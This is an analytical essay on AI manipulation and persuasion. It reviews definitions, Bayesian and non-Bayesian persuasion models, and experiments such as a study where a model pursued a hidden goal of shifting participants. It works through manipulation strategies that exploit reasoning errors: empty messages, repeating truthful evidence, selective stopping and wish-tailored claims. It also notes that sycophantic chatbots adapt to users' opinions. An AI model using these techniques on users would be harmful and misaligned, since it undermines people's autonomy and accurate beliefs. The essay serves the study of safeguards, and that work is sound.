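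Tarsney's standard is meant to be something researchers can approximate by giving real people the information and the time. They don't first have to settle what rationality demands, and he doesn't assume that people in these semi-ideal conditions reason well. Researchers would measure people's beliefs before exposure to a system, after exposure, and after careful research. He estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model and calls it "not remotely realistic" at scale. He therefore proposes training other AI systems to predict the results, flag misleading statements and supply missing context. A guarantee based on this proposal would use a learned model of the reader instead of a Bayesian one, and somebody would have to bound the learned model's errors.

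His definition also only partly solves the vaccine problem. If a person would conclude after full research that vaccines are safe, a message that hides their side effects and makes her more confident that they are safe moves her closer to the belief she would endorse. Under his definition, the message is therefore deceptive about side effects but not about safety.

Manipulation is therefore not the same as causing a departure from Bayes' rule, although a repaired version of this criterion may still be useful. A verifier could check whether a message moves someone's beliefs away from those of a Bayesian who knew the sender's policy, and test the person's choices separately. This would still permit trickery that leads people to the right conclusion. Ruling out such trickery would require a condition on how the influence works.

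### Process, incentives and intent

Such a condition is central to *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024). They call an output rationally persuasive if it is likely to change beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's autonomy or the quality of their decisions. They distinguish *process harm*, which manipulation does even when it fails, from *outcome harm*. Rational persuasion can also lead to outcome harm, for example when good arguments persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal that contains an allergen nobody knew about.

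This account handles the doctor well, because her story improves the patient's decision-making even if it plays on a bias. The news channel is a less clear case, because someone must decide whether a biased selection of true reports misrepresents information. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, since a fitness coach may cite medical evidence and shame a client in the same conversation. Their definition also needs a standard of good reasoning, because to call a pattern of thought a bias, one has to say what unbiased thought would look like. Bayes' rule is a leading candidate for that standard.

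*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) defines manipulation more broadly, also without requiring intent. It counts influence as manipulative if it benefits the system and works by bypassing rational deliberation, by putting the person in a faulty mental state, or by applying pressure. The paper acknowledges that this definition may be too broad, since it covers jokes and stories that play on emotions, but accepts this to err on the side of safety. Tarsney objects that people also bypass deliberation when they simply trust a reliable source.

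Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, do not settle on one definition. They describe four features that a definition might use:

- **Incentive:** influencing people raises the system's reward in training. One can draw a diagram of causes and effects and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning to have that influence, and does not produce it by accident.
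- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off than they would have been without the system's action.

Looking for incentives requires much less knowledge of people than the Bayesian definition, because the diagram only has to show that beliefs affect reward, not by how much. But an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, since a system may fail to learn the behaviour that its training rewards, and an untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by chance. Judging harm requires a baseline for comparison. Carroll and colleagues note that a person's initial state is a poor baseline, because people change anyway and many changes, such as learning the news, are good for them.

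Requiring manipulation to be covert would exclude the news channel, but it would also exclude much that people find objectionable. Tarsney points out that advertisements can manipulate people who know what advertisements are for. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024), a health assistant looks at a user's purchases and tells him to be ashamed of ordering a meal. A developer who thinks of manipulation as hidden influence may overlook this message, while one who thinks of it as social pressure will try to prevent it. Klenk concludes that the concept of manipulation developers choose determines what they build.

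In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Berger (2026) thinks that definitions based only on behaviour, including Tarsney's, miss what makes deception dangerous. They cover simple systems that mislead people without anything like a plan. On Berger's account, a system strategically deceives someone if it causes a belief that it represents as false, and does so because it has a desire-like state that the person hold that belief and expects its behaviour to bring this about. Berger defines these states by their role in guiding behaviour, so even a thermostat has very limited ones. This definition may help researchers who look for deception inside a model. It is less useful for an effect-based guarantee, because a system without a plan can still mislead people.

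### Proving manipulation in a formal logic

Brännström, Sakama and Nieves have tried to make manipulation something that a program can deduce. In *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues* (Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, 2025), a conversation is a network of arguments that support or attack one another. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which supporters raise and attackers lower. Each participant also has a set of beliefs about the arguments and their connections, and three rules update these beliefs:

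1. If a person believes p, believes that p supports q, and knows of no attack on q, she believes q at the next step.
2. If she believes p, believes that p attacks q, and knows of no support for q, she disbelieves q at the next step.
3. All other beliefs stay as they are.

A conversation is a successful manipulation if the listener's belief changes, the speaker intended the change, and the speaker concealed something. Brännström and colleagues apply this definition to the man sentenced to nine years for trying to kill Queen Elizabeth II. When he told a chatbot that he thought killing her was his purpose, it called the idea wise, and when he asked why, it replied that he was well trained. In their model, the strength of this belief starts at 0.2, below their threshold of 0.3 for belief. It rises to 0.8, falls to 0.4 when he questions the chatbot, and returns to 0.8 after the chatbot answers.

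The researchers supplied these beliefs and scores themselves because they could not observe what the man believed. The update rules are also cruder than Bayes' rule, since any unopposed support, however weak, produces belief.

The definition of manipulation seems too broad. In this logic, a speaker intends a belief if she expects the listener to adopt it. She conceals an argument if it bears on the conclusion only through intermediate steps and the listener sees no direct connection between the two. An honest doctor might say that a treatment is safe, hear an objection and truthfully answer it. She expects to convince her patient, and her answer bears on safety only by defeating the objection. She therefore appears to meet all three conditions, which *Formal Verification of Manipulation in Human-Agent Interaction*, a poster by the same researchers, presents as necessary and sufficient for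 manipulation. Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) nevertheless argue in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification* that this kind of method is the way to make agents built on language models safe.

### Do manipulative cues predict changes of mind?

If manipulative techniques reliably produced the changes in belief that people worry about, a verifier could check for the techniques without a model of the reader. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, tests this connection on Gemini 3 Pro. It reports nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India.

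Participants rated their position on a scale from 0 to 100, received one-sided information, and rated it again. A third of them read static cards. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them in a particular direction. One version of its instructions told it to use specific manipulative techniques, while the other did not and forbade it to deceive participants or invent misinformation. The researchers recorded whether people strengthened their initial view or switched sides, and whether they then acted on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

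A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and vilifying outsiders. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions and 8.8% of replies from the other model.

The manipulative instructions more than tripled the number of replies with cues but made no significant difference to the results in public policy. Both versions of the model outperformed the cards there on three of the four measures. In finance, both versions again outperformed the cards on three measures, and the instructions had an additional effect only on how many people strengthened their view. In health, the model with the instructions led more people to switch sides than either the cards or the model without the instructions, which was worse than the cards at strengthening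 people's views.

Participants were less likely to move in the model's direction when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it vilified outsiders or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons.

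Limiting these eight cues would therefore reduce what El-Sayed and colleagues call process harm, but nobody could infer from the limit how far a system will move people's beliefs. The model without manipulative instructions used none of the cues in more than nine in ten replies, and it still changed more minds about policy than the cards did. Some of that change may have been reasonable, because one-sided arguments can contain real evidence. To find out how much, the researchers would have needed to ask participants how likely they thought each argument was if the policy was good and if it was bad, and then compare their final ratings with what Bayes' rule implies.

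## Does neglect of base rates spoil predictions of persuasion?

In many experiments, researchers give people a prior and some evidence, ask how likely a hypothesis is, and compare the answers with Bayes' rule. The answers show systematic errors, two of which matter most for persuasion. *Base-rate neglect* means giving the prior too little weight, and *conservatism* means reacting too little to new evidence. The two can offset each other, so a model that ignores both may still predict well. But a sender who knows about the errors can choose messages for which they don't offset each other.

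### What people underweight

The best-known demonstration of base rate neglect is the lawyer-engineer problem, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised in the early 1970s. As The Behavioral Scientist's *What is Base rate neglect In Behavioral Economics?* describes it, participants read personality descriptions and judged whether each person was a lawyer or an engineer. The experimenters told some participants that 70% of the pool were lawyers, and others that 70% were engineers. These proportions barely affected the judgments, which depended almost entirely on how well the description fitted the stereotype.

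By Bayes' rule, the pool should have mattered a lot. The prior odds that someone is an engineer are 3 to 7 in one pool and 7 to 3 in the other, so the posterior odds for the same description should differ by a factor of 49/9, or about 5.4. A reader who judges the probability to be 50% in the first pool should judge it to be 84% in the second. Some of the error may arise because participants suspect that the experimenter picked the description for effect, which would give them a reason to ignore the pool. Neglect is considerably weaker when they watch or carry out the random draw themselves.

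*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) is a review and meta-analysis of such experiments. Its main conclusion about updating is that people underweight both their priors and the evidence. Benjamin was surprised by how overwhelmingly the experiments show that people infer too little from evidence, even when the samples are small.

Researchers often describe both errors with a formula that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. *Grether's rule* is Bayes' rule with two exponents:

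posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

If α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. An α below 1 is base-rate neglect and a β below 1 is conservatism. The car buyer from the first section has prior odds of 1 to 3 and receives an inspection report with a likelihood ratio of 3. The formula gives these results:

- With α = 1 and β = 1, she ends at 50%.
- With α = 0.5 and β = 1, she ends at 63%. This is above her threshold of 60%, so she buys.
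- With α = 1 and β = 0.5, she ends at 37%.
- With α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, she ends at 50%, just like the Bayesian.

An experimenter who tested the last buyer with only this report would conclude that she follows Bayes' rule. An experiment that starts from even odds can't detect base-rate neglect either, because odds of 1 raised to any power are still 1. The error is largest for hypotheses that are initially very unlikely. With α = 0.5, a prior of 1% has the same effect as a prior of 9% would have on a Bayesian, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 makes the hypothesis seem more likely than not, while a Bayesian would need a ratio of more than 99.

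The formula uses the same β for evidence of every strength, so it can't describe someone who overreacts to weak evidence and underreacts to strong evidence. A sender could exploit this pattern by splitting strong evidence into weaker pieces. Suppose the buyer treats a ratio of 9 as if it were 5, and a ratio of 3 as if it were 3.5. One thorough inspection with a ratio of 9 multiplies her odds by 5. Two partial inspections with a ratio of 3 each provide equally strong evidence in total, but they multiply her odds by more than 12.

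### Does experience correct the error?

A verifier could perhaps treat experienced users as Bayesians if people learned from their mistakes. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, tested this with a standard updating problem in which most participants began by neglecting the base rate. A control group faced a version that offered similar opportunities to learn but made base-rate neglect impossible. In the 2020 working paper, they report that the main group's learning was slow and still partial after 200 rounds of feedback.

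Esponda and colleagues attribute this to a wrong *mental model*, a picture of the problem that leaves out something important. It made participants confident in their first answers, so they paid little attention to feedback that could have corrected them. In an earlier version of the paper, Esponda and colleagues report that base-rate neglect disappeared when participants saw a summary of all the feedback so far that plainly contradicted their beliefs. People can therefore correct the error, but a guarantee that relies on this needs someone to present the evidence in this form, and a system that benefits from the error has no incentive to do so.

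In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how people update their beliefs about an AI system's accuracy. Each of 240 people completed 30 trials with a simulated AI, whose outputs the researchers scripted in advance with a fixed accuracy for each of three tasks: checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. Participants chose whether to accept the AI's output or act on their own. As they saw how it performed, their beliefs about its accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as fast as Bayes' rule prescribed.

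This figure depends on how firm a prior the benchmark assumes. In the usual model for such tasks, the prior works like a record of imagined successes and failures. A 70% prior equivalent to 7 successes in 10 trials rises to 72.7% after another success, while one equivalent to 70 successes in 100 trials rises only to 70.3%. Both updates follow Bayes' rule exactly, so an experimenter who knows only that someone started at 70% can't tell whether a small update reflects a firm prior or a conservative response to the evidence.

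Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. A belief that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next. Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to start each task afresh, but this is debatable, because a system that checks grammar badly may well plan trips badly too. The study measured beliefs about the system's reliability, not about its claims, but reliability matters for persuasion because it determines the likelihood ratio a user should give those claims.

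### Persuading a judge who neglects base rates

If we know what error someone makes when updating her beliefs, we can still calculate how far she can be persuaded. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) extends the concavification method to a large class of updating rules, including Grether's. Under these rules, a person's final belief is a distorted version of the correct Bayesian posterior, and the distortion may depend on her prior. A sender who knows the distortion can work out what the receiver will do at each Bayesian posterior, and the rest of the method is unchanged.

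In the second section's example, 30% of defendants are guilty, the judge convicts when she is at least 50% confident of guilt, and the prosecutor can get a Bayesian judge to convict at most 60% of defendants. If the judge instead has α = 0.5 and β = 1, her prior odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43, count as √0.43 = 0.65, so a likelihood ratio of 1.53 is enough for her to convict. A Bayesian with the same evidence would be only 39.6% confident of guilt. The prosecutor's payoff therefore jumps at a Bayesian posterior of 39.6% instead of 50%, and his best conviction rate rises to 0.3/0.396, or 76%.

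He gets this rate by incriminating, of every 100 defendants, all 30 who are guilty and about 46 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge's verdicts are right in 54 cases out of 100, down from 70 without the investigation. The Bayesian judge's verdicts were right in 70 cases with or without it.

The p/q limit from the second section still holds for a single message if q is the lowest *Bayesian* posterior at which the receiver acts. A verifier can use this limit if it knows the users' distortion, or at least the worst distortion they might have. *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (Massicot et al., 2022) studies a sender who lacks this knowledge and assumes only that the receiver behaves almost like a Bayesian. In the case it analyses, the sender's best policy may not have the simple linear form that works against a true Bayesian.

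### Messages with no content

The prosecutor can do still better by first giving the judge a report that would read the same whether the defendant was guilty or innocent. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so a Bayesian would ignore it. By Grether's rule, however, the judge's odds rise from 0.43 to √0.43 = 0.65, which takes her from 30% to 39.6%. When she then sees the results of the real investigation, her prior odds are 0.65, which she treats as √0.65 = 0.81. The prosecutor can now incriminate 81% of the innocent defendants and get 87% of all defendants convicted.

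Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, proves that starting with an empty message is the best two-message scheme against a judge with α below 1. The figures here come from applying his general formulas to this example. With two empty messages before the real one, the conviction rate is 93%, and with three it is 96%. Kobayashi points out that the rate approaches 100% for any prior as more empty messages are added, because each update pulls the judge towards even odds, which are enough for her to convict.

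The same calculation for other judges shows which of the two errors is responsible:

| α | β | One message | Best two-message scheme | Any number of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 76% | 87% | approaches 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 76% | approaches 100% |

A judge who is only conservative is harder to persuade than a Bayesian, and sending her more messages does not help the prosecutor. The judge in the last row is conservative and also neglects base rates. These errors cancel exactly when the prosecutor sends a single message, so she convicts as often as a Bayesian would, but a prosecutor who sends a sequence of messages can get nearly everyone convicted.

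Kobayashi's main theorem explains the pattern. An updating rule is *divisible* if two messages lead to the same belief whether the receiver processes them together or one after the other. He proves that, under some technical conditions, splitting information makes no difference to any sender, whatever the sender wants, if and only if the receiver's rule is divisible. Grether's rule is divisible only when α = 1, and the value of β doesn't matter because (3 × 3)^β is the same as 3^β × 3^β. With α below 1, the belief after the first message becomes the prior for the second, so when the receiver processes the second message, she discounts the first along with her original prior.

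A stack of blank reports seems unlikely to bring a real judge to 50%. Kobayashi says that such extreme outcomes seem unnatural in some contexts, and that avoiding them may require limiting the number of messages or choosing a different rule. Researchers fit Grether's rule to people's responses to informative evidence, so using it to predict responses to blank reports is an extrapolation.

### Repeating the truth

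A different model of conservatism avoids this problem. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026), the main example is a receiver who moves only part of the way from her prior to the Bayesian posterior. A message that carries no information leaves her belief unchanged, but repeating an informative message moves it further.

Suppose she starts at 50%, always moves half of the way, and faces a sender who wants her belief to be as high as possible. The sender gives her conclusive proof of the truth. If the news is bad for him, she moves to 25%, and he stops. If it is good, she moves to 75%, and he presents the proof again, which takes her to 87.5%. Both cases are equally likely, so her average belief at the end is 56.25%, although the sender has said nothing false. If he repeats the good news indefinitely, the average approaches 62.5%. Azrieli and Das found a more complicated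 scheme that reaches 63.5% and showed that no scheme can exceed 75%. A Bayesian's average would stay at 50%. Repetition works on this receiver because she has not fully reacted to the proof, not because she mistakes it for new, independent evidence, which would be a separate error.

Azrieli and Das also consider a judge who moves half of the way and starts with a 25% belief in guilt. With one message, the prosecutor can get at most a third of defendants convicted, compared with half for a Bayesian judge. But even a result that proves a defendant innocent only lowers this judge's belief to 12.5%, so the prosecutor can keep running tests on that defendant. The tests are nearly always accurate, but if enough of them wrongly indicate guilt, she convicts. Further tests would not work on a Bayesian judge, because proof of innocence would lower her belief to 0% permanently.

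The prosecutor's power over this judge is still limited. When a defendant is innocent, no sequence of messages can raise the judge's average belief in guilt above the 25% she started with. Her belief can therefore be 50% or more for at most half of the innocent defendants. Even if she convicts all the guilty ones, her overall conviction rate can't exceed 25% + 0.5 × 75% = 62.5%.

A verifier could use this kind of limit for people who underreact, but it is much looser than the Bayesian one. For a user who starts at 50% and moves half of the way each time, the limit on false certainty rises from the 1/99 in the second section to 0.5/0.99, or just over a half, under Azrieli and Das's argument. The true maximum may be far lower, but a guarantee can rely only on a proven limit.

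### When do the errors cancel?

The Bayesian model does best when people neglect priors and evidence equally. If α = β, a person's posterior odds are the Bayesian odds raised to the power α, so after one message she is on the same side of 50% as a Bayesian, though less confident. The model then correctly predicts any choice that depends on which hypothesis seems more likely. It may work well for forecasting how the public will respond to a single announcement that the sender has not designed around people's errors.

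A conversation is different, and the danger doesn't depend on blank reports or false statements. Suppose the car buyer has α = β = 0.5, and an assistant can order any number of independent inspections of a faulty car. Each inspection comes back clean for 75% of sound cars and 25% of faulty ones, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 3 and a bad result 1/3. The assistant truthfully reports every result and stops as soon as she is ready to buy.

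The buyer starts at odds of 1 to 3, and bad results never take her lower, since √(1/3 × 1/3) = 1/3. One clean result brings her to at least even odds, and a second in a row takes her to at least √3, or 63%, so she buys. If the assistant continues the inspections, she is certain to buy the faulty car, because it will eventually get two clean results in a row, after 20 inspections on average. A Bayesian buyer would need two more clean results than bad ones, and the chance that a faulty car ever achieves this is 1 in 9. The Bayesian buyer keeps giving every bad result its full weight, while the first buyer halves the weight of all earlier results with each new one.

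This calculation assumes that the buyer revises her belief after each report and uses only that belief as her prior for the next. If she considered all the reports together and applied the exponents once, she would buy a faulty car in 1 case out of 9, just like the Bayesian. Azrieli and Das likewise note that, in their model, the sender gains nothing from a sequence of messages if the receiver distorts her belief only once, at the end. They also cite an experiment in which, for a large share of participants, the latest belief was not enough to predict the next revision. These participants were apparently still using something from earlier messages, so it is probably too pessimistic to assume that they rely only on their latest belief.

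Measuring α and β with single messages can't determine the risk, because the same exponents are compatible with both 11% and 100%. A verifier would need experiments with long sequences of messages, including some in which the sender decides when to stop. Until such experiments exist, limiting the number of messages would protect this buyer better than requiring every message to be true.

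## Do people believe what they want to believe?

People make the errors of base-rate neglect and conservatism whether or not they care about the answer. *Motivated reasoning* is belief updating that depends on which conclusion a person would like to be true. Bayes' rule has no term for such a preference, so in a Bayesian observer model, wishes can affect only the step from belief to choice. If the car buyer from the first section badly wants the car, she may buy it at a 45% chance that it is sound instead of requiring 60%. But an inspection report with a likelihood ratio of 3 should still raise her estimate of that chance from 25% to exactly 50%.

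If she reasons from her wishes, they change the belief itself. One can describe this by adding a term to Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × motive factor

The motive factor is 1 for a Bayesian. For a person whose wishes affect her beliefs, it is above 1 when she likes the conclusion and below 1 when she dislikes it. With a factor of 1.6, the same report brings the buyer's belief to 62%, and she buys the car even at her old threshold. An experimenter would not have predicted this from her reactions to coloured balls drawn from urns, because few people care what colour a ball is.

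### The death penalty experiment

The classic evidence for motivated reasoning comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They selected 48 Stanford students with firm views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Every student read about two fictitious studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other the opposite. After reading the results, methods and criticisms of each study, the students rated how far their views had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8. By the end, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents 1.7 points further against. Each side also found the study that agreed with it more convincing.

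Two equally strong studies with opposite results should leave a Bayesian roughly where she started, so the students' reported polarisation would be a clear failure of the model if their beliefs had really moved apart. They may not have, because the students were estimating their own change of mind, and people may answer such a question by reporting how strongly they feel. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also observed polarisation on capital punishment in self-reported changes.

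Other researchers asked people for their attitudes before and after seeing the evidence and took the difference. Guess and Coppock (2018) write in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* that no replication using this measure has found polarisation. That is a little too strong, since Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that genuine polarisation is "real but infrequent".

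The experiment also had no control group. All the students saw the same mixed evidence, so nobody could compare them with similar students who had seen something else. When Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment with the original wording, supporters and opponents who read one study on each side again reported moving in opposite directions. But Guess and Coppock had also randomly assigned other participants to read two studies in favour, two against, or combinations that included an inconclusive study. When they compared these groups, supporters and opponents had moved in the same direction. On both sides, reading two studies for deterrence rather than two against it raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale.

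### People who disagree move together

Guess and Coppock ran two more experiments of this kind. In one, a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw graphs for or against gun control, or no graphs, within weeks of the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. In the other, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage, and the researchers compared those who saw two on the same side with those who saw one on each side. The table gives the estimated effects of the evidence on people who initially opposed or supported the proposition.

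| What the researchers measured | Evidence | Effect on opponents | Effect on supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred minimum wage | For a higher wage | +$0.60 | +$1.40 |
| | Against | −$0.70 | −$1.70 |
| Belief that the death penalty deters crime (1 to 7), per study read | For deterrence | +0.31 | +0.12 |
| | Against | −0.20 | −0.36 |
| Share favouring stricter gun laws | For stricter laws | +2 points | +1 point |
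| | Against | −3 points | −7 points |

Every effect in the table has the same sign for both sides. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence, though only 11 were statistically significant. Coppock calls this pattern "persuasion in parallel", and his book of the same name collects further experiments, replications and reanalyses.

The two sides do not always shift by the same amount. Supporters of a higher minimum wage moved more than twice as far as opponents. In the death penalty experiment, belief in deterrence shifted equally on both sides, but support for the penalty shifted by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. These figures reflect a small correction in the later *Errata*.

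The differences in size also don't seem to come from motivated reasoning. A motivated reasoner should react more to welcome evidence, but the groups in the table reacted more to unwelcome evidence in four of the six comparisons. One reason is that 93% of gun control supporters in the control group still favoured stricter laws, so evidence for such laws could hardly raise that figure. Bayes' rule predicts the same asymmetry. Someone who is 90% confident rises only to 96% after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour, but falls to 75% after equally strong evidence against.

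Later studies have also mostly failed to reproduce the finding that corrections backfire. In one well-known study, some readers became more convinced of a false claim about weapons in Iraq after reading a correction. Guess and Coppock report that Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran 36 versions of that study on different issues and found backfire in only one. Wood and Porter's full series covered 52 issues and more than 10,100 people, and none of its corrections reliably backfired.

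Guess and Coppock do, however, cite two experiments, the second a replication of the first, in which correcting a myth about vaccines made people who distrusted vaccines less willing to get vaccinated. They also point out that an average can move in the expected direction while some individuals move the other way. Their estimates of the effect on each person had the expected sign for only 77% of people who saw evidence against a proposition, although none of the estimates with the unexpected sign was statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence is enough to reject backlash as a general rule, but a verifier whose guarantee has to cover every user could not assume that it never happens.

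### Wishes need reasons

These results fit an earlier theory from Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda distinguishes the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion from the goal of reaching a particular one. Someone who wants a particular conclusion still tries to be rational. She searches her memory for facts and rules that support it, and accepts it only if she can build a case that would convince a dispassionate observer. For example, a student who wants to believe that he will do well at university may recall more of his successes than his failures, and invent a theory about why his personality suits academic work. He doesn't notice that he could have used other memories to build the opposite case.

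People therefore believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits", in Kunda's words. A plain graph that contradicts somebody's opinion leaves her few ways to justify it. But this limit depends on how hard it is to find reasons, and a chatbot can write a plausible case for almost any conclusion in seconds. A user who could not have justified a belief she wants to hold may be able to with the chatbot's help. The experiments on capital punishment and gun control do not test this, because participants could not ask for better arguments.

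It is easier to find evidence about how people search for reasons than evidence that their wishes guide the search. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) showed in two experiments that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute those arguments, and judge them to be weaker. A Bayesian might do much the same, since someone who is confident in a belief has reason to doubt a source that contradicts it. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s raised this objection against the whole field, arguing that people might reach self-serving conclusions only because their earlier beliefs made those conclusions more plausible.

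### Isolating the motive

An experimenter can avoid this objection by using a message whose credibility does not depend on the recipient's earlier beliefs. Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, based such a message on participants' own guesses. Participants answered factual questions on subjects such as immigration, crime and climate change by giving their median guess, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to exceed or fall below. A source then told them that the answer was above their guess or that it was below. The source either always told the truth or always said the opposite, and participants judged how likely it was to be truthful.

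Suppose a participant's median guess is 20 and a source tells her the answer is higher. A truthful source sends this message if the answer is above 20, and a lying source sends it if the answer is below 20, each of which she considers 50% likely. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message should not change her trust in the source. This is true whether her guess is 20 or 2,000, and whether she started out trusting or suspicious. If she trusts the source more when the message suits her politics, her earlier beliefs cannot explain why.

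In Thaler's working paper *The Fake News Effect* (2020), participants rated a message as about 9 percentage points more likely to be true when it favoured their political side than when it favoured the other. The standard error was 0.6 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and Thaler replicated the result.

The inference relies on participants giving their true medians. If a participant shifts her guess towards the other side, a message that favours her own side really is more credible to her. A small shift would be enough. If she initially finds both kinds of source equally likely, a guess that she privately thinks has a 54.5% chance of being too far towards the other side would produce the whole gap. But this explains the result only if people on both sides shift their guesses towards their opponents.

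A gap of 9 points in trust also distorts beliefs about the facts. Suppose a participant who first considers both kinds of source equally likely gives a welcome message a 54.5% chance of being true and an unwelcome one a 45.5% chance. After the welcome message, she thinks it 54.5% likely that the answer lies on the side of her guess that she prefers. After the unwelcome message, she thinks it 45.5% likely that the answer lies on the other side, which leaves 54.5% for the side she prefers. Either message makes her more confident of the answer she prefers, which violates Bayes plausibility. The gap corresponds to a motive factor of 0.545/0.455, or about 1.2.

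### News about oneself

People also have preferences about subjects other than politics. In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius and colleagues (2022) gave people feedback about their own abilities and compared their updates with Bayes' rule. Participants reacted too little to feedback overall, and gave positive feedback substantially more weight than negative. Both errors were much weaker in a control experiment where the feedback didn't affect anyone's ego.

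Grether's rule can describe this asymmetry if β is larger for good news than for bad. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.5 for good news and 0.25 for bad, and a person receives ten favourable and ten unfavourable reports, each with a strength of 2. If she starts at 50%, her odds rise by a factor of 2^0.25 with each pair of opposing reports, and she finishes at 85%, whereas a Bayesian would finish at 50%. A sender could therefore make her overconfident with accurate, balanced feedback.

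The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than the evidence from politics. Thaler describes the results of studies that compare good and bad news as mixed, so a verifier could not assume that people generally have a larger β for good news.

### Average shifts and tailored conclusions

Thaler's result is compatible with the parallel movements that Guess and Coppock found, because a small motive factor is hard to see when there is real evidence. For example, suppoters and opponents of a policy might all consider a factual claim in its favour 50% likely, then see evidence for the claim with a likelihood ratio of 3. Bayes' rule would move everyone to 75%. With a motive factor of 1.2, supporters would reach 78% and opponents 71%. Both groups would move a long way towards the claim, and a survey would need many participants to detect the difference between them. Backlash would occur only if the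 motive factor were larger than the likelihood ratio.

If the groups are equally large, their average is 74.8%, which is within 0.2 points of the Bayesian prediction. A Bayesian model could therefore predict the average effect of a public announcement almost perfectly while being wrong about every individual who heard it. The errors cancel because the same message pleases some people and displeases others.

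A sender who talks to people one at a time can keep their errors from cancelling out by telling each person something she would like to hear, so that the errors all have the same sign. Sycophantic chatbots already adapt to the opinions users voice, and adapting to their wishes would be a small further step. Opinions and wishes can differ. For example, a smoker may believe he is in danger but want to hear that he isn't.

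The sender gains more if the motive factor applies again with each message. Ten messages that carry no evidence but favour a welcome conclusion would take a person from 50% to 86% if each multiplied her odds by 1.2. If the factor applied only once, she would reach only 54.5%. Thaler's participants judged single messages, so his experiment cannot distinguish these cases. Kunda's theory suggests that wishful belief should level off when the person runs out of reasons for it, though the sender may be supplying those reasons.

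If motive multiplies a person's odds by at most M with each message, the second section's 1/99 limit on false certainty becomes M^n/99 over n messages. With M = 1.2, the limit is about 6% for ten messages and exceeds 100% after 26. With M = 2, it exceeds 100% after only seven. The value 1.2 is an average over many people and several political topics, but a guarantee requires the largest value for any user on any topic the system may raise, which the studies by Thaler and by Guess and Coppock do not provide.

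Studies of conversations with AI have not yet filled this gap. In the Google DeepMind experiments from the third section, the researchers recorded which position people held but not which one they wished were true.

A developer could at least test for tailoring without knowing M, by running the system with simulated users who differ only in what they hope to hear and checking whether its factual claims change. A system that passed could still exploit wishes that nearly everyone shares. Most people would like to be talented, healthy and right about their investments, so a single flattering message on these subjects can shift a whole population's beliefs in the same direction.

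## Why do retracted claims keep their influence?

In experiments, retracting a claim usually reduces its effect on people's beliefs but often doesn't eliminate it. If retractions returned people to the beliefs they would have held without the claim, a guarantee against AI manipulation could be much more permissive, because it would only have to ensure that someone corrects every false claim in time.

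Psychologists have studied this in two forms. In *belief perseverance*, people keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was invented. In the *continued influence effect*, people keep using a claim in their reasoning after it has been retracted.

### Invented scores and a warehouse fire

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) demonstrated belief perseverance in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters told them that they had done well or badly. The experimenters later explained that they had assigned these results at random beforehand. Participants understood and accepted the explanation, but the false feedback still affected how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do in future. Observers who had watched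 both the task and the explanation also kept their false impressions.

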